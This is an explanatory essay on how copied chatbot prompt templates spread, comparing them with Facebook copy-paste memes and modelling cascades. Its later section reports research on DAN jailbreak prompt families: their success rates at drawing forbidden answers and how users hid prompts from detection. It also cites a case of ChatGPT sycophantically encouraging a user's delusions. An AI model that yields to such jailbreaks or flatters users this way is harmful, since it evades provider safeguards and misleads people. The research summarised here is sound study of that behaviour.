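# Viral prompt templates: how copied prompts spread online and what they do to chatbot conversations

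## What a prompt template is and why copies of it produce similar conversations

A prompt is the text a person gives a chatbot. Many people copy prompts from a Reddit forum, a TikTok video, a Discord server or a website instead of writing their own, sometimes changing a few words before pasting them in. A prompt written for other people to reuse is a prompt template. Some templates have gaps to fill in, and others are complete. A popular template can start a very large number of conversations, which tend to develop similarly because they begin with similar text. The author of a single post can therefore have some influence over what a chatbot tells many strangers.

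### How "/human" reached a stranger's chat window

The "/human" trick is a harmless recent example. Adding "/human" to a request is supposed to make ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, answer in less robotic prose. Amanda Caswell tried it in September 2026 for the technology site Tom's Guide, in *I tried the viral '/human' ChatGPT trick*, and reported that it worked. By then the trick had been circulating for at least eleven months.

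The "/human" prompt probably descends from a post on r/ChatGPTPromptGenius, a Reddit forum where people swap prompts. The post promised "secret codes" for ChatGPT, and a handout, *ChatGPT Prompt Genius*, preserves its wording. The five codes are "ELI5" ("explain like I'm 5"), "TLDR" for a summary, "Jargonize:" for a professional tone, "Humanize:" for a natural one, and a study method named after the physicist Richard Feynman. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT has secret codes* brought four of them to a wider readership. By July 2025, *10 Cheat Codes To Use With ChatGPT*, by the newsletter writer angelastewartai, had expanded the list to ten. In October 2025, Pulse Nigeria's *ChatGPT Hacks* listed "/human" instead of "Humanize:". Nobody seems to have documented this change, but Pulse Nigeria's list also has the summary code, the jargon code and an "ELI10", so independent invention looks unlikely. Brennan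 Thompson's *Hot Tip for Anyone Using ChatGPT!* passed "/human" on to the members of an online community. A reader of any of these pages could then open ChatGPT and type "/human" before a request for a food-photo caption, as in Pulse Nigeria's example.

"Humanize:" and "/human" are variants, or edited copies, of one template. A template and its variants form a template family. Whoever counts the family's members decides how similar a prompt must be to belong.

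Users put codes like these before whatever they want to ask, while other templates mark where the user's text should go. *The Prompt Artists* (Chang, Druga and colleagues, 2023) describes heavy users of image generators at a technology company who wrote prompts with "slots" so that others could reuse a visual style with their own subject. *Wordflow* (Wang, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2024) presents an experimental text editor in which the slot is a variable. The editor replaces the variable with the passage the user has selected, then sends the prompt to the model.

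### What the model reads before it answers

"/human" is ordinary text that the model reads along with the rest of its input, though the slash makes it look like a built-in command and Pulse Nigeria presented it as a hidden one. A blog post on Towards AI describes slash commands of this sort as short text instructions that don't activate any secret OpenAI mode. The confusion is understandable because ChatGPT does have some real slash commands. López (2026) notes in *Estos comandos te ayudan a personalizar ChatGPT, Gemini y Claude* that typing a slash in ChatGPT's text box brings up suggestions.

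A model may read much more than the pasted prompt before it answers. All the text it reads is called the context. The context begins with instructions from the provider, the company that runs the chatbot and can see its conversations. These instructions may cover what the model is, how it should behave and which app the user has open. If the user has switched on memory, the context also includes details from past conversations. The earlier messages in the current chat follow, and the text the user has just pasted comes last.

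From this the model builds its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, draws one, adds it to the text so far and repeats. If C stands for the context and t₁, t₂, t₃ for the tokens of the answer, the chance of a particular answer is

P(answer | C) = P(t₁ | C) × P(t₂ | C, t₁) × P(t₃ | C, t₁, t₂) × …

C appears in every factor, so a template can affect every word of the reply, and two strangers who paste the same template share part of C at every step. The reply then becomes part of the context for the next turn, so the template's early influence can continue past the first exchange.

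Three things can still make the conversations differ. First, the model draws tokens at random, so two people with identical contexts can get different tokens early on, and each later token depends on the ones before it. Second, memory gives each user a different C. Third, the users may not be talking to the same model. *Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini All Shipped New Features Nobody Announced* (Jalloh, 2026) describes the settings that a casual user could have left in different positions in November 2026, including ChatGPT's choice of model and a slider for how much thinking it does. Google's Gemini had a menu of modes that ran on different underlying models. The choice of model matters for templates because, as Wang and colleagues point out, a prompt that works well on one model can work much less well on another.

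The template also makes up less of the context as a chat goes on. Adler (2025), in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, analysed more than a million words of transcripts in which ChatGPT encouraged one user's delusions for nearly a month. A sixty-word template would be less than 0.01% of that text. The case is an extreme example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them even when this makes its answers less accurate. Conversations can also resemble one another because of tendencies like this, which the model shows whatever the user pastes.

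### How similar the answers are

Several groups have measured how similar the answers to a single prompt are. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had many models answer each of 100 open-ended prompts 50 times. Individual models gave repetitive answers, and different models gave strikingly similar ones. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) cites work by Wenger and Kenett in which models' responses to standard creativity tasks were much more similar to one another than people's responses were.

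*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) roughly estimates how much of this similarity comes from the shared prompt. The usual method converts each response into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and calculates the cosine similarity of two lists, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. The paper applied this method to pairs of responses that answered the same prompt with different ideas. For example, one response might use a river as a metaphor for time and another might use a thief. These pairs still scored about 0.70 to 0.72 because they shared a language, a topic, a rough length and a chatty register. Much of the measured similarity therefore comes from asking the same question twice, but not all of it, since pairs from the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas.

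The critique found that even the 0.8 threshold is only a modest guide to whether two responses share an idea, and *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), a comparison of 18 models, warns that the same similarity score can mean different things under different embedding models. None of the prompts were viral templates, and the experiments drew their answers independently, without a user's memory or earlier messages in the context. Copies of a template in real use probably produce more varied answers than these. The floor of about 0.7 applies best to real use, since it reflects the effect of a shared opening by itself.

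### What a template fixes

A page on a University of Pennsylvania website, *Here are 7 prompts that can humanize AI written texts*, reproduces seven templates credited to an account called @yourchatgptguide. All seven set the same task in advance, which is to rewrite a passage, and each has a "[paste text]" gap where the user adds the passage.

Two of them also give the model a character, a "professional human editor" in one and a senior editor in the other. A persona prompt is a text that tells a chatbot which character to play. A character card is a persona prompt in a fixed, shareable format, and a seed prompt is a template that people share to call up a supposedly awakened AI persona. The choice of character can change the substance of an answer as well as its tone. The University of Georgia's *28 Tips to Take Your ChatGPT Prompts to the Next Level* suggests countering sycophancy by having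 ChatGPT play an inquisitive ten-year-old who critiques your ideas.

Templates can also specify the form of an answer, separately from the task or character. Most of the Pennsylvania templates ask for varied sentences or smoother transitions, and "ELI5" and "TLDR" mainly set the level and length of the answer. Tom's Guide's *I tried 14 ChatGPT 'cheat codes' to unlock its full potential* tested a second popular Reddit list, which is mostly about working style, format and wordiness.

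The template's task, character and form all reach the model as words in the context. The user's expectations, which come from the post around the template, may not reach the model, but they affect how the user reads the answer. Pulse Nigeria tells readers that "/human" makes text better at getting past AI detectors, a claim they cannot check by looking at the output. In *I tried the viral ChatGPT selfie prompt that’s taken Reddit by storm*, Barlow (2026) describes asking ChatGPT for a picture of itself in December 2026 and getting something unlike what he had imagined. Someone in that position can accept the picture or try again until it looks like the ones on Reddit. People who keep trying and then post the result will make the template look more consistent than it is.

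### Where people share templates, and what counts as proof

On forums, the evidence that a prompt works is mostly what other users say about it. Thompson ended his post with a poll on which modifiers members already used, and asked them to share a prompt along with the text it had produced. The poll drew six votes and the post drew eighteen comments. Not everyone who shares a method includes the output. *Tracing Everyday AI Literacy Discussions at Scale* (2026), a study of online creative communities, counts posts that describe a method as "workflow sharing" whether or not they include results.

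Short videos do better in this respect because viewers see the prompt and the answer together. The Daily Dot reported that in May 2025 a TikTok user asked ChatGPT to repeat the character "Æ" 500 times, and the video played the babble that came out. Another user made a new variant just by changing the symbol, asking for 500 sparkle emojis instead.

Chat servers can also show the prompt and the result in the same place. Wang and colleagues describe the Discord server of the image generator Midjourney, where users run prompts in front of each other and have dedicated sections for critique. Prompt libraries rely more on numbers. In Wordflow's library, users can sort shared prompts by how often people have run them, copy one with a click, edit it and share it again. Many libraries offer less. For example, anfernee's shared page *Here are over 40 shortcut commands to control ChatGPT's response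 style* gives each command a description, an example request and a cell to copy from, but no sample answer.

Browser extensions can hide the template from the user. With the Chrome extension *Master ChatGPT with /shortcuts*, a user types "/poet" and the extension has ChatGPT write a full prompt on the spot. Two people who type the same command may therefore send different prompts, and neither has seen evidence that their prompt works well.

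Writers for news sites and newsletters describe their own trials of templates. TechRadar's *I use these 5 simple ‘ChatGPT codes’ every day* reports what ChatGPT told its writer about guitar modes. Tom's Guide's *I used the ChatGPT ‘pencil’ prompt* prints a stiff paragraph before and after ChatGPT rewrote it using a 64-word template. The second version is easier to read, but the article compares it only with the original, and a plain request to make the paragraph less stiff might have worked as well. This weakness is common in such demonstrations, which show that the model can produce a good answer with the template but not whether it needed the template.

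Most of these channels are old for this field. TikTok was full of ChatGPT tips within weeks of the chatbot's release in late 2022, and by 2024 Wang and colleagues had listed several prompt communities and three marketplaces that sold prompts. Jailbreak prompts, which are meant to make a chatbot give answers its provider has forbidden, also moved from forums to prompt libraries. In 2026 a common route is from Reddit to a news site whose writer tries the prompt, as happened with the selfie request. Short videos are still important, and so are the chatbot Grok's public replies on X. However, this ranking is based on examples, and the two news sites that appear most often in them, Tom's Guide and TechRadar, have the same publisher.

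### Views, copies and conversations

Reports about viral prompts often don't distinguish between the numbers of post views, copies of the prompt, and conversations started with it.

View counts are the easiest figures to find and the least informative. Sternlicht (2023) reported in *Meet the TikTokers getting huge followings by blowing people's minds* that the #ChatGPT tag had over 446 million views in early January 2023. That figure counts a person who watched ten videos as ten views, and it includes people who never opened ChatGPT and videos with no template in them, such as one with 682,000 views about building a content-marketing business. Some viewers are hostile. The creator thelimitlessjess says in *They'll Never Know ChatGPT Wrote It For You (steal my prompt)* that her TikTok posts on humanising AI text "blow up" and also bring her a lot of hate comments.

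Two newsletters, PromptEdge and The Human Guide, published the secret-codes list in nearly identical words, PromptEdge under the title *5 ChatGPT Codes Power Users Won’t Tell You About*. A search for a sentence from the list would find at least these two copies, which would show that the text had spread but not whether any subscriber had typed a code into a chatbot.

Only the provider can count all the conversations that use a template. Wordflow's run counts measure actual use, but only inside Wordflow. The number of conversations can be far lower than the number of copies, or far higher, because TechRadar's writer needed to read the list only once to use it every day, and anyone can retype "/human" from memory. Even complete records would not always show whether someone had copied a very short template. "TLDR" was internet slang long before anyone called it a secret code, so a provider that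 found it at the start of a million requests could not tell how many of those users had seen the list. The pencil prompt would be much easier to trace, because two people are very unlikely to type the same 64 words by chance.

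## Copied status messages on Facebook and what they show about the spread of text

Before people pasted prompts into chatbots, Facebook users pasted messages into their own status updates, following instructions in the messages to do so. These statuses are the best-measured forerunner of copied prompts. Facebook kept nearly all the copies, the time of each one, and the friendships between the people who posted them, so researchers could see how the wording changed and make a good guess at whose version each person had copied.

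### How people changed what they copied

*Information Evolution in Social Networks* (Adamic, Lento and colleagues, 2014) used anonymised Facebook data from April 2009 to October 2011. Facebook had just raised its 160-character limit on statuses, which had left little room for both a message and an instruction to repost it. It didn't yet have a share button, so people copied the text by hand. The researchers, two of whom worked at Facebook, collected statuses containing English phrases such as "copy and paste" and sorted them into 4,087 "memes" with over 460 million posts in total. Each meme is a message together with its edited copies, much like a template family.

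To sort the texts into memes, the researchers split each text into overlapping runs of four words and compared texts by the runs they shared. A text started a new meme if its cosine similarity to every existing meme was below 0.2. After identifying the main memes, the researchers used a looser threshold to assign the remaining variants to them. Other thresholds would have produced different memes and variant counts.

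One widely copied Facebook status message began "No one should die because they cannot afford health care". It said the same about going broke because of illness, and asked readers who agreed to post it for the rest of the day. People posted one exact wording more than 470,000 times. A version that began with "thinks that", to follow the poster's name, had 60,000 copies. Facebook's data science team found 121,605 variants in 1.14 million status updates, according to Gizmodo's *How Conservatives Hijacked a Pro-Obamacare Facebook Meme*. The top wording made up about 41% of the posts, while the average variant had fewer than ten copies.

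Adamic and colleagues found that people changed the text in about 11% of copies. They compared each post with the versions that the user's friends had already posted. If none matched exactly, they counted the post as an alteration and linked it to the friend's version that needed the fewest character changes. This probably undercounts the editing, since some people will have copied a less similar version. If each copy has an 11% chance of being changed, a text has only about a 31% chance of staying the same through ten successive copies.

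The uneven popularity of the variants doesn't require some wordings to be better than others. Adamic and colleagues used a model called the Yule process, in which every existing post is equally likely to produce the next copy and each copy has a fixed chance of introducing a new variant. A variant that already has many posts gets copied more often, simply because there are more posts to copy. When alterations are rare, the proportion of variants with exactly y posts is close to

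1 / (y × (y + 1))

In the model, about half of all variants have a single post, a sixth have two, and a few have a very large number. The real distributions had this shape for 121 of the 123 largest memes. Other processes can produce the same shape, but the model also used a meme's alteration rate to predict how unevenly its posts would be divided among its variants. That prediction matched the data well for memes that spread almost entirely between friends.

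Some wordings were copied more than others. Variants containing "please post this as" had about 2.6 times as many copies as other variants of the same meme, and those with "paste if you agree" had about 2.8 times as many. Variants predicting that most readers won't repost the message but a worthy few will averaged 11 copies, against 7 for variants overall. This taunt appeared in 144 memes, and in 102 of them the person who introduced it had used it before or had a friend who had. Variants that accidentally included Facebook's button labels were only a quarter as popular as usual. Nobody assigned these phrases at random, so some of the advantage may come from the people who used them or from other edits they made at the same time.

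Most edits were at the start or end of the text. A four-word sequence from the middle of a meme's most popular variant survived in 70% of the other variants, compared with 59% for the first four words and 50% for the last four. This is partly because people miss the first or last words when they select text, and because the cursor sits at the end after they paste.

A few memes told people to change the text, for example by adding their place of birth. More than half of the copies of these memes were altered, and a copy counted as altered even when the person followed the instructions perfectly. People from the same large city also produced identical variants without copying each other.

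Editing could also reverse a message. Adamic and colleagues scored users' politics from −2 (very liberal) to +2 (very conservative), using the affiliations on their profiles. People who posted the health-care wording averaged −0.87, while those who posted a version against "Obamacare" averaged 0.96. Other versions joked about zombies or about being unable to afford beer. Of the 61,979 people who posted a version that wasn't about health care, 93% had a friend who had posted a health-care version. The researchers concluded that seeing the original makes people more receptive to a parody. That may be right, but with over a million posts in circulation, many people who never posted a parody must have had such a friend too.

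### When a text keeps spreading

A cascade is the chain of copies that descends from one original post. Its growth depends on the reproduction number, R, which is the average number of new copies that each copy causes:

R = people reached per copy × share of those people who copy

Suppose each copy reaches 200 people and 0.4% of them copy it. R is then 200 × 0.004 = 0.8. The original leads to 0.8 further copies on average, those lead to 0.64, and so on. The whole cascade, counting the original, averages

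1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … = 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5 copies

If 0.6% of people copy it instead, which is two more in every thousand, R is 1.2 and the sum has no limit, so the cascade can keep growing. Even then, if readers decide independently, about 69% of such cascades die out by chance. The others slow down when most of the people who might copy the text have already seen it.

These rates are realistic. Naumzik and Feuerriegel, in *Detecting False Rumors from Retweet Dynamics on Social Media* (2022), found that on average 0.27% of a user's followers shared a tweet. At that rate a post would need to reach about 370 people per copy for R to pass 1.

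The way people are asked to join in affects both parts of the formula. In *Do Diffusion Protocols Govern Cascade Growth?*, Cheng, Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) studied 98 of the largest cascades on Facebook between mid-2014 and early 2016, which produced over 117 million posts. They distinguished four ways of passing something on. In the first, people reshared a post with a tap. In the second, they added a frame to their profile picture, where it stayed visible. In the third, nomination, participants completed a task and named friends to go next, as in the Ice Bucket Challenge, where they filmed themselves pouring iced water over their heads. In the fourth, participants asked for volunteers and gave each one a task, such as posting a song by an artist whose name began with a certain letter.

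| How people joined | Cascades studied | Exposures per participant | Average delay | Spread due to the best-connected 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resharing a post | 34 | 79 | 23 seconds | 14% |
| Adding a profile frame | 56 | 160 | 2.6 minutes | 37% |
| Being nominated | 5 | 6 | 12.3 hours | 3% |
| Volunteering | 3 | 52 | 3.6 hours | 8% |

Nomination reached few people at a time but persuaded a much larger share of them. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to social pressure, since someone named publicly by a friend loses face by ignoring the request, while nobody notices a person scrolling past a funny picture. The most demanding kind of cascade was also the largest on average, with about 6 million participants compared with about 1 million for reshares, and effort mainly slowed the cascades down.

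Cheng and colleagues also report a reproduction number (R) of about 1.8 for all four types, and suggest that successful cascades make up for a small audience with a high rate of joining. This figure isn't comparable with the 0.8 and 1.2 above, since it covers only participants through whom at least one other person joined. The average over all participants in a finished cascade has to be slightly below 1, because everyone except the originator joined through one earlier participant. The researchers also chose cascades that had already become huge, which excludes nomination chains that nobody took up, so we can't use the similar values of R to estimate how often each type fails.

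A text can be copied many times even when R is low. If a celebrity shows a text to a million people and 0.4% copy it, there are 4,000 copies at once. If each copy starts an ordinary cascade with an R of 0.8, the total is about 20,000. A recommendation algorithm can show a text to just as many people even if the person who posted it has no followers. *How did Ebola information spread on twitter* distinguishes broadcasts from person-to-person spread by measuring the percentage of retweets that came directly from the original tweet. A high percentage points to a broadcast, and long chains of retweets point to person-to-person spread.

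### False news and the shape of a cascade

The best-known study of these patterns, *The spread of true and false news online* (Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, 2018), examined about 126,000 cascades of fact-checked news stories on Twitter from 2006 to 2017, involving around 3 million people. False stories spread "farther, faster, deeper, and more broadly" than true ones. True stories rarely reached more than 1,000 people, while the top 1% of false cascades reached between 1,000 and 100,000. True stories took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people. Their retweet chains never exceeded ten steps, while false chains reached 19.

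The accounts that spread false stories had fewer followers on average, so follower counts didn't explain the difference. After adjusting for the original poster's followers, activity and account age, Vosoughi and colleagues estimated that falsehoods were 70% more likely to be retweeted than true stories. Removing bots didn't change the main results. Fact-checkers might have picked unusual rumours, so the researchers had three students check a separate set of 13,240 cascades, which gave nearly identical results. In earlier Facebook data, however, true rumours got more shares each. Vosoughi and colleagues gave this less weight because the sample was smaller and missed the rise of false news after 2013.

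In *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size*, Juul and Ugander (2021) asked whether a cascade's depth and breadth provide any information beyond its size. Larger cascades tend to be deeper and broader whatever they contain. When Juul and Ugander compared true and false cascades of equal size, the differences in shape disappeared.

Juul explains in *What does who-infected-who tell us about contagion?* why this could happen if false news simply has a higher R. In a standard epidemic model, a higher R makes large cascades more likely. But any two cascades of the same size need the same number of transmissions, and their shape depends on the order of events and on who passes the story to whom, neither of which R affects. A cascade of 100 people is therefore equally likely to be long and thin whether R was high or low.

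False news still spread further in this data, probably because people were more willing to pass it on, but the data don't support the claim that it spreads by a different route. In Stanford News' *The best way to counter fake news is to limit person-to-person spread* (2021), Ugander therefore argues that restraining large accounts or flagging long chains would slow true and false news equally. He prefers measures that make people less likely to share false stories, such as asking them to consider accuracy before they share.

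Some differences remain after matching cascades on size. Juul and Ugander found that videos, images, news and petitions still differed in the shape of their cascades when the cascades were of equal size. In *Mechanisms of True and False Rumor Sharing in Social Media* (2022), Pröllochs and Feuerriegel studied individual retweets of true and false rumours, and their findings also held when they controlled for cascade size.

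The shapes of the cascades are partly guesswork, because Twitter's data attributed every retweet to the original poster and researchers had to infer the steps in between. DeVerna, Pierri and colleagues (2024), in *Information diffusion assumptions can distort our understanding of social network dynamics*, rebuilt the cascades from the 2018 study under other plausible assumptions about who had copied whom. For cascades of more than about 100 posts, the new versions had little in common with the old ones, and depth and breadth changed too. The 2018 method assumed that nobody retweets an account they don't follow, which is a poor assumption now that about half of the "For you" feed on X comes from such accounts. The size of a cascade doesn't depend on these assumptions, so the finding that false stories grew larger is more reliable than any finding about their depth.

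### Short-video feeds

On TikTok the algorithm largely decides how many people each copy reaches. *Just Another Hour on TikTok* (2025) describes a nearly complete collection of the posts from one hour in April 2024, about 5 million posts that averaged roughly 2,500 views. A few hits account for much of an average like this. *Shorter Is Different* (2024) compares two Chinese platforms, Kuaishou for short videos and Bilibili for longer ones. On Kuaishou, the top videos got a larger share of attention and viewers shared less per view, but ordinary creators had a relatively better chance of a hit.

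*Platform architecture determines whether recommendation algorithms can shape information quality* (Saeed, Broniatowski and colleagues, 2026) simulated what happens when a feed ranks posts by popularity. In its model of TikTok, where any post can reach any user, the share of posts that anyone saw fell from 16.9% with a chronological feed to 0.2% with popularity ranking. The posts that were still seen were mostly early ones, and their quality was close to random. The same change had no detectable effect in the Reddit model, where posts stay inside communities.

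The real TikTok feed is more personal than this. In *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok*, Baumann, Arora and colleagues (2025) used bots with set interests and found that the feed strongly amplified videos matching those interests, usually within the first 200 videos watched. Someone who lingers on ChatGPT tips would probably start to see more of them, while other users might never see any.

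Posts that people share more readily can also reach a smaller audience. *Fear Doesn't Go Viral, It Lingers* (Shin, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2026) analysed 97,234 TikTok videos about food. The typical video that tried to scare people got 62% fewer views than other food videos, but after adjustments, viewers shared it 1.7 to 2.1 times as often per view. People also kept commenting for longer. Among videos by the same creators, the sharing ratio fell to 1.22, so part of the difference may reflect who makes frightening videos. Shin and colleagues couldn't tell whether viewers were returning to old videos or TikTok was showing those videos to new people, because only TikTok has that data.

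### From statuses to prompts

People copy and edit prompts much as they did statuses, so prompt families probably have a similar structure, with a few dominant wordings and a great many variants that hardly anyone uses. Useful phrases should also move between families. As with the birthplace games, a template with a gap, such as "[paste text]", will seem to change with almost every use if the user's own text is counted as part of it. Researchers need to remove that text before comparing copies.

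The main difference is that posting a status also showed it to the poster's friends, while pasting a prompt into a chatbot shows it to nobody else, so people can use a prompt without spreading it. Suppose that each post of a prompt reaches 200 people, of whom 5% try it and 0.4% post it again. R is 0.8 and the cascade averages five posts, as before, but those posts lead to 50 people trying the prompt. A prompt can therefore get a lot of use while its public cascade is dying out. Requests to Grok on X are an exception because they are public, so other people can see and copy them.

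Prompts also give their users a private result within seconds. Someone who reposted the health-care status could see whether friends reacted, but the text had no other function. A prompt user can drop a wording that gives a poor answer, so which prompts get copied may depend more on how well they work, as it did in the game Tensor Trust. The social pressure behind "paste if you agree" and public nominations is also much weaker when nobody can see whether a person has tried a prompt, though it can still affect whether they post the result.

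Most uses of a prompt leave no public trace, which makes R very hard to measure. Adamic and colleagues could match a status to earlier posts by the user's friends, but a chatbot provider that receives a pasted prompt usually can't see the post it came from. TikTok and Reddit can see the post but not what its readers paste elsewhere.

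## The DAN prompts on Reddit and Discord

DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", is a family of jailbreak prompts that people shared in 2023 to get ChatGPT to give answers it was supposed to refuse. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) tracked this family and many others from December 2022, the month after ChatGPT's release, to December 2023. They could see what people posted but not what anyone pasted into a chatbot, so their figures show how the prompts spread but not how much people used them. The models they tested are now obsolete, and one of the forums they studied no longer exists.

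### How the researchers collected the prompts

The researchers collected prompts from 14 sources: three Reddit forums, six Discord servers that they found through a public directory, three prompt websites (AIPRM, FlowGPT and Jailbreak Chat) and two datasets that other people had compiled. This gave them 15,140 prompts, including 1,405 that users had labelled as jailbreaks. Of the jailbreak prompts, 425 came from Reddit, 469 from Discord, 509 from the websites and two from the datasets. These figures add up to exactly 1,405, so a text that appeared both on Reddit and on a website seems to have been counted twice, and there were probably fewer than 1,405 different texts.

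The labels are a weak point. On r/ChatGPT, for example, a post counted if its author had tagged it "Jailbreak", and on r/ChatGPTJailbreak every shared prompt counted. Shen and colleagues had three people classify a sample of 400 prompts, and they agreed almost perfectly (a kappa score of 0.925, where 1 is perfect agreement). This shows that people can tell a jailbreak prompt from an ordinary one, but not how often the users' own tags were right. Piet, Chow and colleagues, who reused the data to build a jailbreak detector in *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025), called the labels inaccurate and relabelled the prompts by hand.

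Shen and colleagues then sorted the 1,405 prompts into 131 groups by similarity of wording. These groups are template families as the term is used here, and like the Facebook memes, they depend on the rule used to sort them. The total changed little with the sorting method, as the three others they tried gave between 127 and 140 groups.

The group named "Basic" contains the original DAN prompt and its close variants, but "dan" is also among the most distinctive words of three other groups in the top eleven. People evidently kept the name while changing the text enough to put it in a different group. Searching for the name would therefore find more DAN prompts than comparing the wording.

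### Who spread them

Shen and colleagues counted 803 accounts that had posted a jailbreak prompt, excluding contributors to Jailbreak Chat, whose names the dataset lacks. Of these, 632 (78.7%) did so only once. The researchers infer that amateurs did most of the sharing. The data don't distinguish authors from copiers, so some of the one-time posters may have been passing on someone else's prompt.

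The researchers found 28 much more persistent accounts, which had posted jailbreak prompts over more than 100 days and averaged nine prompts each. These accounts made up 3.5% of the total but posted about 250 prompts, nearly a fifth of those with a known account. The user of the busiest account, on Discord, refined and shared 36 prompts on three servers between February and October 2023. This user also moved quickly from prompts for GPT-3.5, ChatGPT's original model, to prompts for GPT-4 and Google's Bard.

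The families were just as uneven. About nine in ten had fewer than nine prompts. On average, these small families appeared on two sources, came from two accounts and lasted 42 days, while the larger ones appeared on seven sources, came from 24 accounts and lasted 208 days.

Part of this difference is simple arithmetic. A family with more posts has more chances to include another account or another source. The same is true of its lifetime, which the researchers measured from the first post to the last. If n posts fall on random dates within a year, the average gap between the first and the last is

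365 × (n − 1) / (n + 1) days

Two posts would be about 122 days apart and 30 posts would span about 342 days, even if none of the authors had seen each other's posts. Juul and Ugander dealt with a similar problem by comparing Twitter cascades of equal size. Nobody seems to have done this for the prompt families, so we can't tell from the figures how much longer people stayed interested in the successful ones.

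### What the prompts did to the answers

To measure the effect of the prompts, Shen and colleagues had GPT-4 write 390 questions in 13 categories that OpenAI's rules excluded at the time, and checked the questions by hand. They took five prompts from each of the 11 largest families, combined every prompt with every question, and asked each combination five times, for a total of 107,250 queries per model. Another language model judged whether each reply answered the question, and its judgements matched human ones about 90% of the time.

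GPT-3.5 answered 41% of the questions without a jailbreak prompt and an average of 68.5% with one. The questions covered categories such as legal and financial advice, which it often gave without a jailbreak prompt. The rate rose much more for questions about illegal activity, from 5% to 52%, and the best prompt got an answer to these every time. For political campaigning, the prompts slightly reduced the rate, from 97% to 90%.

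Shen and colleagues emphasise that the prompts also worked on other companies' models. The best ones did, but the average effect was smaller. GPT-4 went from 44% to 69%, close to the result for GPT-3.5. Google's PaLM 2 rose only from 53% to 56%, and Dolly, an open model that already refused very little, barely changed.

The prompt family also affected the tone of the answers. Over 22% of replies to one family's prompts were toxic by an automatic measure of offensive language, compared with 0.01% for the original DAN family. A reply could therefore break OpenAI's rules without using offensive language.

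### Did the better prompts spread further?

Shen and colleagues suggest that the large families may have spread because their prompts worked. Users would have had reason to share and adapt a prompt that succeeded, while one that failed would soon have disappeared. This is plausible because people could try a prompt and see the result within seconds, and commenters often discussed whether the posted prompt worked.

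The researchers also sampled 129 prompts from the smaller families and tested them on GPT-3.5 with the same questions. Their average success rate was 64.4%, compared with 68.5% for the large families. The gap was similar in the six categories that GPT-3.5 refused most often without an added prompt, where the averages were about 55% for the smaller families and 60% for the large ones. This difference seems too small to explain why the large families reached 24 accounts and the smaller ones two.

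About 67% of the prompts from large families succeeded more than 80% of the time, compared with 39% of those from smaller families. A person who picked a prompt from a large family was therefore much more likely to get a reliable one. The average success rate for large families was only moderately higher because their other 18 prompts did badly. Those prompts must have succeeded less than a third of the time on average.

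Some of those 18 may have worked well for the people who shared them. In one test, a prompt from a family Shen and colleagues called "Exception" led the model to refuse to write campaign emails, because the prompt was meant for sexual role-play. The researchers had to count this as a failure, but the prompt's users probably had no interest in campaign emails. A fixed list of forbidden questions can't measure success for every user, and some had more innocent purposes. *Sidestepping ChatGPT's guardrails 'like a video game' for jailbreak enthusiasts* (Metz, 2023) describes a student who preferred jailbroken imitations of Ernest Hemingway and a professor who wanted ChatGPT to predict the winner of a college basketball tournament.

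Timing is another difficulty. In *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023) tested successive versions of DAN and found that later versions succeeded more often, the newest in all 200 attempts. They attributed the older versions' weaker results to OpenAI having begun to block them. If so, a prompt could do badly in a test because it had been popular long enough for OpenAI to notice it. Shen and colleagues tested every prompt on the same versions of the model, regardless of when people had first shared it, so they couldn't distinguish a prompt that had never worked well from one that had worked well before OpenAI began to block it.

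The votes on Jailbreak Chat don't settle the matter either. Visitors voted prompts up or down according to how well they worked, and could change their votes later, so a prompt that stopped working could lose support. But as Piet and colleagues explain, the site listed the prompts with the most net votes first. More people would have seen and tried those prompts, giving them the same kind of advantage as the common wordings on Facebook.

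Effectiveness probably helped the DAN prompts spread, since few people would keep sharing a prompt that never worked. To find out how much it helped, researchers would need to test each prompt in the week it appeared and then count its later copies.

### From forums to websites

The earliest DAN prompt in the data is from 8 January 2023, on r/ChatGPTPromptGenius, the same forum that later carried the "secret codes" behind "/human". From 9 February, variants appeared on other Reddit forums and on Discord. The prompt may have existed before 8 January, because the dataset has no jailbreak prompts from r/ChatGPT, the largest of the three forums, before February 2023, and it doesn't cover X or 4chan.

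Prompt families generally appeared first on Reddit or Discord and reached the websites last, an average of 23 days later. Metz reports that Alex Albert, a computer science student at the University of Washington, set up one of these websites, Jailbreak Chat, in early 2023 and filled it with prompts he had seen on Reddit and other forums, along with some of his own. Visitors could add more.

Until August 2023, Reddit and Discord together accounted for between 62% and 100% of each month's jailbreak prompts. From September, more than 75% came from websites. Shen and colleagues describe this as a change in users' habits, but by then FlowGPT was the only website left in their data, as their Jailbreak Chat prompts end in May and their AIPRM prompts in June. Two of the large prompt families that arrived late, including the role-play family above, appeared only on FlowGPT. Some of the shift may therefore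 reflect a new kind of prompt that suited FlowGPT rather than old prompts moving there.

The websites also changed how people shared jailbreak prompts. Shen and colleagues noticed that users had begun to package a prompt with a model and release the two as a service, using Reddit and Discord more to advertise it. A visitor to such a service could start a conversation without copying the prompt, or perhaps without reading it, so counts of copied text would miss these conversations.

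### Keeping a prompt secret

The family of prompts that the researchers called "Anarchy" spread much more slowly. It began on Discord and took 109 days to reach the websites and 142 days to reach Reddit. Shen and colleagues read the discussions on Discord and found that people had asked others not to post the prompts on public platforms, to avoid detection.

A jailbreak prompt could stop working for everyone once OpenAI noticed it, whereas a "paste if you agree" Facebook status lost nothing when more people posted it. So each user who wanted the prompt also had a reason to keep it from other people. The members deliberately kept the reproduction number (R) low by limiting how many people each copy reached.

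It is hard to tell how common this was, because the researchers searched a public directory for servers with "ChatGPT" in their descriptions and looked only at the 20 with the most members. A group that wanted secrecy is unlikely to have listed itself there. Some prompt families that appear small and short-lived in the data could have had many users on servers the researchers never saw.

### The November 2023 change to ChatGPT

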